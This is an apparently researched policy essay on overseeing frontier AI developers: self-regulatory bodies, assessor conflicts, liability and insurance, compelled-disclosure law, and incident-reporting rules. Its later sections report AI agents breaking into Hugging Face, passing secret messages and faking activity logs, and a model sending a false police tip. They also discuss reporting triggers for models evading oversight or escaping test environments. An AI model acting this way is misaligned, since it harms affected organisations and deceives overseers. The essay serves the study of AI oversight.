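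Industry experts usually draft NERC's standards. Each standard needs a two-thirds vote from a body representing utilities, large customers and others, then approval from NERC's independent board and finally from FERC. FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to address a problem, but it can't write the standard itself. NERC and its regional partners audit companies and can impose fines of more than $1 million a day for a violation, which FERC can review. In 2019 NERC proposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity rules but withheld the company's name for security reasons. An AI body might often withhold names too, which would leave customers unable to avoid the offender.

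Industry voting can be slow. In February 2011 a freeze disabled power plants in Texas and caused blackouts. Staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners prepare their plants for cold weather, but NERC relied on voluntary guidelines for years. A worse freeze in February 2021 left millions of Texans without power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August, and they took effect in 2023.

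In *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024), the legal scholars Joshua Macey, Shelley Welton and Hannah Wiseman criticise self-regulation through NERC and argue for more government control. They accept that self-regulation may have made sense when monopoly utilities ran nearly every part of the electricity system, because those utilities had the necessary expertise, resembled one another and had much the same interest as the public in avoiding blackouts. Competition has since made it less clear who is responsible when the power fails, and climate change calls for knowledge outside NERC's field. They also think NERC's structure favours established fossil-fuel companies.

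Frontier developers have the expertise, and there are few enough of them to meet in one room. Their interests match the public's less well, because each gains by releasing a powerful model before its rivals. A small industry also gives each company a lot of influence. If five developers voted on a rule that needed two-thirds support, any two could block it. The public agency would therefore need the power, which FERC lacks, to write a rule itself when the industry won't.

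### Peer review in nuclear power

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry created an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each site about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer uses them when it sets premiums.

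The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine anyone and relies instead on operators' interest in each other's safety. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this relationship. Some AI companies are in a similar position, since a disaster caused by one developer's model could bring severe restrictions on the rest.

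Even so, peer pressure worked better when a regulator backed it. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a damning assessment, and the owner's top executives left.

Sharing was also easier for nuclear operators than it would be for AI developers. In the 1980s most were regional monopolies, so one utility lost little by showing its methods to another. An inspector from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn things worth billions. An industry body for AI would need its own permanent inspectors, and it would have to prevent its members from using it to agree to limit competition.

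### The White House accord

Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, each proposed an industry body for AI in 2026, and the idea also came up in the Treasury. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the administration's AI task force and could permit companies to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton has experience supervising FINRA from chairing the SEC between 2017 and 2020.

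So far, companies have made only voluntary promises. Under the September 2026 accord with President Trump, they agreed to set up strong internal controls, create teams to run them, work with independent outside auditors and form an independent committee to oversee the teams (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

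Each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that these controls should ensure models don't access digital systems "in unexpected ways". The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

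An auditor could start work a month before the company has to have any standards to audit. The standards are internal, so a company could make them easy to meet. The companies have also set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Still, the accord could put auditors inside six companies well before Congress passes a law, and their experience would help anyone writing one.

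| | Who must take part | Who approves the rules | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | SEC, for most rules | Expulsion from the industry |
| NERC | Owners, operators and users of the main grid | FERC | Fines of more than $1 million a day |
| INPO | Nobody by law, but every US nuclear operator belongs | The industry | Poor ratings and higher insurance costs |
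| White House accord | The six companies that agreed to its deadlines, voluntarily | Each company | None |

### When the company pays its assessor

An assessor that depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. The accord and the original FRONTIER Act both have the developer hire its own assessor.

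This problem would be worse in AI because assessors would have so few customers. A large accounting firm can lose one client without much harm, but an assessor with two frontier developers as clients could lose half its income if one left. The bill's section on verification doesn't stop a company from moving to another licensed assessor after a bad report.

The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for these assessors to the Under Secretary. The rules must require assessors to report their funding sources and to check the independence of their staff and leaders. Such rules could catch an assessor that owns a developer's shares or sells it consulting services. They would do much less to limit the influence of the ordinary assessment fee, or of an employee's hope that the developer will later hire her.

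The bill gives assessors one good reason to be strict. An assessor loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had warned about the problem and the company ignored its advice. An assessor worried about its licence would therefore put its doubts in writing. But the threat works only if somebody discovers the inadequate safeguards, and there may never be a catastrophe that reveals them.

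Injured people could rarely sue the assessor. The bill makes a licensed assessor immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity fits poorly with Fathom's hope that verifiers will be accountable for real-world outcomes. It has a practical purpose, since few insurers would cover a small firm against a billion-dollar claim, but it means an assessor would risk losing little besides its licence.

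Having someone other than the developer assign the assessor is more promising. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59 percent did.

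For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment alone contributed. A smoke reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgment about catastrophic risk. The experiment is still strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

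Congress could adapt the FRONTIER Act fairly easily. The Under Secretary already collects fees from large developers to pay for registration, and could collect more to pay assessors. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which could serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Officials would need to order some of these extra assessments at random, so that assessors never knew which of their reports would be checked.

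Assigning assessors to developers would weaken the market that Hadfield and Clark have in mind, because assessors would no longer compete for developers' business. They could instead compete for assignments, if the government gave more of them to the most accurate assessors. Assignment would also achieve little if the Under Secretary had licensed only one or two assessors.

Companies would probably resist having assessors assigned to them. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, after agencies paid by the sellers had given top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The final law required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

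The FRONTIER Act's remaining safeguard is a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The office would count the licensed assessors, judge whether they could meet demand and look for threats to their independence. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law. Very large developers wouldn't need an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients, so that report would probably come before compulsory assessments began. If the Under Secretary never licensed such an assessor, the requirement would never start, and the yearly report would be the main warning to Congress.

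## The case for liability and existing law

In the United States, a company whose product hurts someone can be sued under laws that don't mention AI. Negligence law covers carelessness, product liability law covers defective goods, and consumer-protection law covers unfair or deceptive business practices. People who would rely on these laws think the laws already give frontier developers strong reasons to be careful. They also suspect that requiring filings, audits and approvals would mainly protect the companies big enough to afford them.

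Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Salesforce conference on September 15, 2026 that AI needs no new laws or regulations. He called safety an engineering problem, not a legal one, and said market forces already discourage companies from selling products they don't trust (Infobae, *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones*, 2026). He has also urged G20 countries to regulate real-world problems instead of "theoretical harms" (The Standard, *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on 'theoretical' harms*).

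Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument on the same day as Huang's speech. He wrote that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). According to The Standard's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, he added that developers would face "significant" liability if their models caused harm, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to make it more secure.

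Weeks earlier, Zuckerberg's company, Meta, had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. By comparison, California can seek at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

Courts have begun to apply the same laws to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that develops or uses an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The injured person must still prove the rest of the case.

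A legislature has to guess which precautions will matter, whereas a court can look at what a company knew and did before a particular accident. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, writes that jury trials revealed that Meta had hidden evidence of serious harm to children. But she adds that these revelations came almost a decade after the company began its self-governance efforts.

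### Stigler's theory of regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In his account, an industry can use the government's power to compel people, which no company lawfully has, to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Established companies often prefer limits on entry to subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it.

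Politicians can supply these favours, and an industry can provide the votes and money they need. Voters could object, but it is rarely worth their while. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $10 each and gives the $100 million to five companies. Each company gains $20 million, which is enough to pay for a great deal of lobbying. A customer would spend more than $10 worth of time just finding out about the rule.

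Stigler therefore expected regulation to favour established companies, even when its stated purpose was public safety. In one test, he examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

Frontier AI has some of the features that Stigler described. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and OpenAI has proposed making CAISI the main federal overseer. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* favours regulation but warns that CAISI could end up serving the industry, noting that virtually every AI company belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency. The Standard reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI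 companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules.

But a company's support for a rule doesn't prove that the rule favours it. A careful developer would also want a law that made its careless rivals spend as much on safety as it does. Companies also lobby against rules out of self-interest. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so Huang has a commercial interest in fast development with few restrictions. Asking who bears the cost of a proposed rule is more useful than asking who supports it.

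### What the rules cost a new laboratory

Many compliance costs are roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. Both have to write a safety framework, protect the model's weights, run a whistleblower channel, prepare reports and deal with an auditor. If this work costs $10 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion and 20 percent for one that brings in $50 million.

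Waiting for approval could cost a newcomer much more than the paperwork. Suppose a laboratory that spends $20 million a month must wait 90 days for permission to release its first model. It spends $60 million before it can sell anything, while an established rival keeps earning money from its older models. A shortage of assessors would lengthen the wait. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, argues that even a temporary order to stop development could put a small developer out of business, because investors leave and engineers take other jobs before the case closes.

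Legislators have mostly dealt with this problem by giving larger companies more duties. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million hours on the fast chips in the earlier example, which would cost roughly $56 million to rent at $2 an hour. A start-up with a dozen engineers is unlikely to spend that much on one model. If it did, it would have only the basic duties that the state laws place on every frontier developer. Under the original FRONTIER Act, only the very large developers would need a licensed assessor.

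Compliance costs are most likely to strain mid-sized companies. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual audit under that bill. The $10 million cost of compliance would be 17 percent of its revenue but only 3 percent of its yearly AI spending. That would be a burden, but it probably wouldn't decide whether the company survived.

These tiers put the heaviest duties on the established companies, the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts. The theory is more worrying for licensing, where size-based tiers are much less useful because a regulator can't exempt a small laboratory whose model might help someone make a pathogen. The regulator could instead set firm deadlines and charge small applicants lower fees. Amuse on X also suggests publishing assessors' waiting times and letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor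 to another, so that they can change assessors without repeating a year's work.

### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. How much it protects a company against a reporting law depends on what the law requires the company to say.

The most lenient test comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, which lets a state require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. Intermediate scrutiny, the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires the state to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. If the required speech isn't commercial, courts generally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state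 must then show that its rule is very narrow and serves a compelling interest.

The most relevant recent decisions come from the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California but not in New York or Illinois. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the court upheld an Oregon law on drug prices. When the price of certain drugs rises 10 percent or more in a year, the manufacturer must report its costs and profits to a state agency and explain the increase. The agency publishes most of this information but ordinarily withholds trade secrets. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular products on the market.

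A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had ruled the other way in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), on a California law about children's privacy and safety online. The law required businesses to write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court held that this requirement made companies "opine on potential harm to children" and was probably unconstitutional. The quotation appears in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog.

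On November 9, 2026, the same court reached both kinds of result in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. California's SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found these were facts relevant to investors and compared them to product warnings. The law would also require companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, but the court thought those emissions were too remote from the companies' own business for the reporting to count as commercial speech.

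A companion law, SB 261, requires companies to publish their financial risks from climate change. The judges ruled that it probably violates the First Amendment because it demands predictive and subjective judgments, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The ruling was preliminary, and one of the three judges would have blocked the emissions reports as well.

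| What companies must report | How the court classed it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Drug costs, profits and reasons for price rises | Commercial speech | Law upheld |
| A company's own emissions | Commercial speech | Duty in force |
| Summary of AI training data | Commercial speech | Duty in force; company has appealed |
| Emissions by suppliers and customers | Noncommercial speech | Probably unconstitutional |
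| Financial risks from climate change | Noncommercial speech | Probably unconstitutional |
| Risk that children see harmful material | Compelled opinion | Probably unconstitutional |

Elon Musk's xAI challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal trial judge refused to block the law, reasoning that the information helps customers choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The judge applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. At the appeal hearing in November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's argument, Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026).

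Most of SB 53 looks fairly safe under these decisions. A model's release date, intended uses and test results are facts about the developer's own product. In a safety framework, the developer explains how it makes decisions, much as a drug company in Oregon has to explain a price rise. The published summary of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge. Like the climate-risk reports, it requires a prediction, in this case of a rare event that might depend on what strangers do with the model.

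California could reply that the danger comes from the company's own product, and that SB 53 leaves the company free to conclude that the risk is small. It could also distinguish *NetChoice*, where the harm in question was children seeing lawful speech, because testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent has much less to do with anyone's opinions.

Confidential filing doesn't remove the problem. The children's law required companies to disclose their risk reports to the government, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) notes, and it still lost. Secrecy might also weaken one of the state's arguments. Courts have classed reports as commercial speech partly because they inform buyers or investors, and nobody outside the agency reads a confidential report. But confidential filing compels less public speech from a company, and governments have long collected tax returns and bank records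 this way. A law would be safer if it demanded facts, such as which tests a company ran and how often its safeguards failed, and let a government examiner write the opinion.

Lawsuits can weaken disclosure laws even when the state is likely to win in the end. California has been unable to enforce SB 261 since November 2025. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who supports the training-data law, as warning that repeated challenges could pause and restart AI laws unpredictably while models keep improving.

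### Where liability falls short

Zuckerberg's argument about competition is much stronger for faulty products than for catastrophes whose victims never bought anything. Customers can punish a developer whose agent ignores their instructions, but they have less reason to do so when the agent follows them and harms somebody else. A criminal, for example, would want an obedient model that was good at breaking into hospital computer systems.

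Liability is supposed to protect people outside the company, but the limit on what a company can lose affects how much it spends on safety, as well as whether it releases a model. Suppose a laboratory worth $2 billion is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm. Another round of testing would cost $30 million and halve that chance, preventing $250 million of expected harm. But the laboratory can lose only $2 billion, so the testing would reduce its own expected loss by just $10 million, and it would save money by skipping it.

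Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe. The problem is worse for a small company than for a large one with the same model. This is a drawback of tiered laws, which impose the fewest duties on small companies, even though liability restrains them least.

Victims also have to find out what happened. If a criminal uses an AI agent to destroy a hospital's records, the hospital may never learn which company's model was involved, let alone whether that company had ignored a warning. American courts can make a company hand over internal documents, but usually only after the plaintiff has filed a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible. A victim who needs the documents to learn those facts may never be able to file such a complaint.

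Mandatory filings could make liability more effective, because an incident report written within days preserves evidence that might otherwise disappear before anyone sues. The report would help private victims only if they could eventually obtain it, and SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law.

Khan takes a position between relying on existing law and building a new regulator. She wants state and federal enforcers to use product liability, negligence, consumer-protection and criminal law against AI companies now, and to hold executives personally responsible where the law allows. California's suit against OpenAI is an example of this use of existing law. Khan also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, breaking up the largest AI companies and "truly independent supervision". Like Khan, Huang says that AI companies already operate under the law, but he would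 rely on existing law alone.

### When insurance could help

Insurance can give a judgment-proof company a financial reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. If the law required the $2 billion laboratory to carry $20 billion of cover, halving the risk would reduce a fair premium by $100 million. That saving would exceed the $30 million cost of the tests, as long as the insurer could check that the laboratory had done them properly.

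Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when an insurer's influence outweighs this effect. An insurer can inspect a company, raise its premium, refuse to cover it or pay for safety research. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

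Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurance could do the most good against catastrophes that harm outsiders, where customers put little pressure on developers. He doubts that the right kind of insurance will appear without a legal requirement. He proposes that a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Developers couldn't meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, and a single insurer wouldn't have to lower its standards to keep clients.

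American law makes nuclear plant operators share the cost of a large accident. Each large plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion, so a severe accident could exhaust the American pool.

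Insurers also have no history of catastrophic claims involving frontier AI to calculate premiums from. They would have to rely on test results, security inspections and records of near misses, which developers would have to provide to get cover.

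## What should be filed, how often, and can it be believed

Prosecutors, examiners, assessors and insurers all need information that, at first, only the developer has. But reports take time to write and read, so a legislature should be able to name the decision each one would inform and know how someone could detect a false one. The laws and proposals so far contain seven main kinds of filing.

| Filing | Decision it informs | Main readers | Public? | What could show it was false |
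|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which companies to oversee | Regulator | Usually a list of names | Records of chip purchases or rented computing |
| Safety framework | Whether a company's promises are good enough | Public, legislators, assessors | Yes, with redactions | Records of promised tests that the company skipped |
| Release report | Whether to use or restrict a new model | Customers, researchers, regulator | Yes, with redactions | Outsiders' own tests of the model |
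| Internal-use report | Whether to inspect a model before its release | Regulator | No | Test records, staff, assessors inside the company |
| Incident report | Whether to respond or warn others now | Regulator; police in an emergency | No, except yearly totals | Victims, system logs, staff |
| Near-miss report | Which safeguards to repair | Regulator, perhaps other developers | No | System logs, staff |
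| Report on automated AI research | How soon to review the company again | Regulator | No | Computing records, interviews with researchers |

Registration is the least burdensome filing, and it makes the others enforceable, because an agency can't demand a missing report from a company it doesn't know exists. The original FRONTIER Act would require it only of large developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an essay from the Canary Institute, suggests extending it to every frontier developer. That seems sensible because the form is so short.

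Release reports are the easiest for outsiders to check. If a company reports that its new model almost never helps with cyberattacks, researchers with ordinary accounts can ask the model for such help and publish what happens. A U.S. House bill would require companies to publish these reports in a machine-readable format so that others can verify them.

An internal-use report is much harder to verify, and it may be the government's only warning about the most capable models. California's version is weak. It covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company can report less by assessing less. The statute, as quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, also lets a company replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the state in writing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to agree to the change.

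Confidential reports can go to readers other than the regulator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give details of training runs and planned uses only to governments, because this information is commercially sensitive. Test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and a company might reasonably want to keep it from competitors.

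The newest proposal is for developers to report on automated AI research. Advisers to Governor Newsom recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An examiner can compare that figure with the company's computing records. A claim that AI has made research 50 percent faster is much harder to check, because it depends on a guess about how fast the work would have gone without AI.

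### What triggers an incident report

An incident report has no due date until an incident occurs, so the definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. Besides the FRONTIER Act, the table includes two other federal bills and the recommendations from Newsom's advisers.

| Law or proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that injures or kills someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
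| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, including some deception by a model | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents, including some deception by a model | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including theft of weights even if nobody is hurt | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act (original) | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
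| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade control; theft of weights and credible attempts at it; some dangerous capabilities; near misses | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing serious harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents, but not those during structured testing | 15 days |
| Recommendations to Newsom | A wider range of incidents than SB 53 covers | 48 hours |

The FRONTIER Act's triggers are much like California's but don't mention death or injury, so a developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company's lawyers might argue that it had kept control if it could still switch the model off. In an essay, the Canary Institute interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and asks Congress to say so explicitly.

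Deadlines also depend on when the clock starts. California counts from the discovery of an incident. The FRONTIER Act counts from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so the developer couldn't wait until it had finished investigating to report, though it could correct the report later.

If developers have to report only events that caused harm, an agency will miss most of the events it could learn from, including near misses that might show which safeguard is failing. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They count an event as an incident if it caused harm or could have done so. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported incidents harmed nobody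 and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Nobody knows the ratio for frontier AI. But the worst accidents should be very rare, so an agency that requires reports only after harm occurs could go years without receiving one, and the first might describe a catastrophe.

Wei and Heim also found that companies take advantage of unclear or narrow definitions. When a federal agency was vague about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem the agency had identified. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. After states closed that loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches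 fell by 13 percent.

### A bill that covers near misses

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), he wanted the government to have "the information needed to act quickly". LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477, referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

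The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has no fixed computing threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models to cover, giving particular weight to what they can do. Their developers would then have to report, among other things:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, resist shutdown or get access it isn't supposed to have;
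- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt that had a credible chance of succeeding;
- capabilities that could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or make weapons capable of mass harm;
- evidence that a model can greatly speed up or automate AI research.

The bill also covers near misses. A developer must file a report if one of these events was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and was avoided only through luck or someone else's actions. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment while the network happened to be down. SB 53 wouldn't require a report of that event, but Moran's bill probably would.

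Two of the triggers need work. The one on AI research applies to what a model does "when unprompted". Most automated research presumably starts with an instruction from staff, so a company could argue that the trigger rarely applies. The trigger on evading control could apply too often, because it sets no minimum level of seriousness. If people used a model 100 million times a day, and it tried to open a file without permission in one use out of a million, the developer would owe the government 100 reports a day. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can overwhelm an agency with reports of little use. The Secretary could avoid this by requiring individual reports only for serious events, plus a regular count of minor ones with details of a random sample.

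The bill's most debatable feature is the protection it gives companies that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments couldn't use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. They could still use the information to deal with a danger or enforce the reporting duty. A company would also remain liable if investigators proved the same facts from other evidence.

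This would encourage frank reports. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. The best-known scheme of this kind is in aviation. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish the people who file them. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the federal rail regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part.

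Frontier AI looks more like rail than aviation in this respect. Its developers compete intensely and share little technical information. NASA's practice of removing names from reports would also do little good, because there are only about five developers and a description of the model would often identify the company.

Protecting reports from prosecutors may also make companies less careful. One study found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies took more care when a prosecutor would hear about their failures. Wei and Heim conclude that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, and that policymakers may need separate ones. Moran's bill protects reports of both near misses and actual harm. Separate systems for AI could instead protect only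 reports of near misses, where nobody has a loss to sue over, and let prosecutors use reports of actual harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the OpenAI agents' actions from July 9 to 13 and found that the activity inside the company's systems lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The public first heard of the intrusion from Hugging Face, which announced it on July 16. The public learned whose models were responsible five days later, on July 21, when OpenAI said it had investigated and found that they were its own, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

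The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting earlier irregular activity in May. Reuters has since linked OpenAI to a separate incident that month, in which agents took over a German website.

SB 53 didn't require a report on any of this. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The break-in hadn't killed or injured anyone. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, but SB 53 requires a report of deception only if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

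The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, if "loss of control" includes escaping from a test environment. The 72-hour reporting period would have started when OpenAI had good reason to believe its models had escaped. If that was no later than Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by July 19, two days before the public found out. A duty to report near misses might have helped more because, depending on what OpenAI saw in May, it could have brought in officials two months before the break-in.

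We can't yet judge from California's experience whether companies file honestly. The state doesn't appear to have published a count of the incident reports it has received under SB 53, and its first annual summary isn't due until 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. If that is right, the company's public statements covered only about a third of the incidents. No court has tested these figures, and they don't mean that OpenAI's models carried out 80 successful attacks. SB 53 also didn't require OpenAI to publish the rest.

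In September, before that lawsuit, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Since the attack, OpenAI has also called for a stronger SB 53.

### A false police tip and an understated risk report

A strict deadline doesn't help when the developer hasn't noticed the incident. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic itself disclosed the wider problem of Claude taking unintended actions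 on real websites. The company called the impact minimal, but stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations.

If a company takes 60 days to notice an incident like this one, shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to three would reduce the total delay by only 12 days, from 75 to 63. Halving the time it takes to notice would save 30 days. A law that sets a deadline should therefore also require developers to monitor what their agents do outside the company. Hugging Face noticed the intruder in its own systems, but a police department that receives one more false tip has little reason to suspect an AI model.

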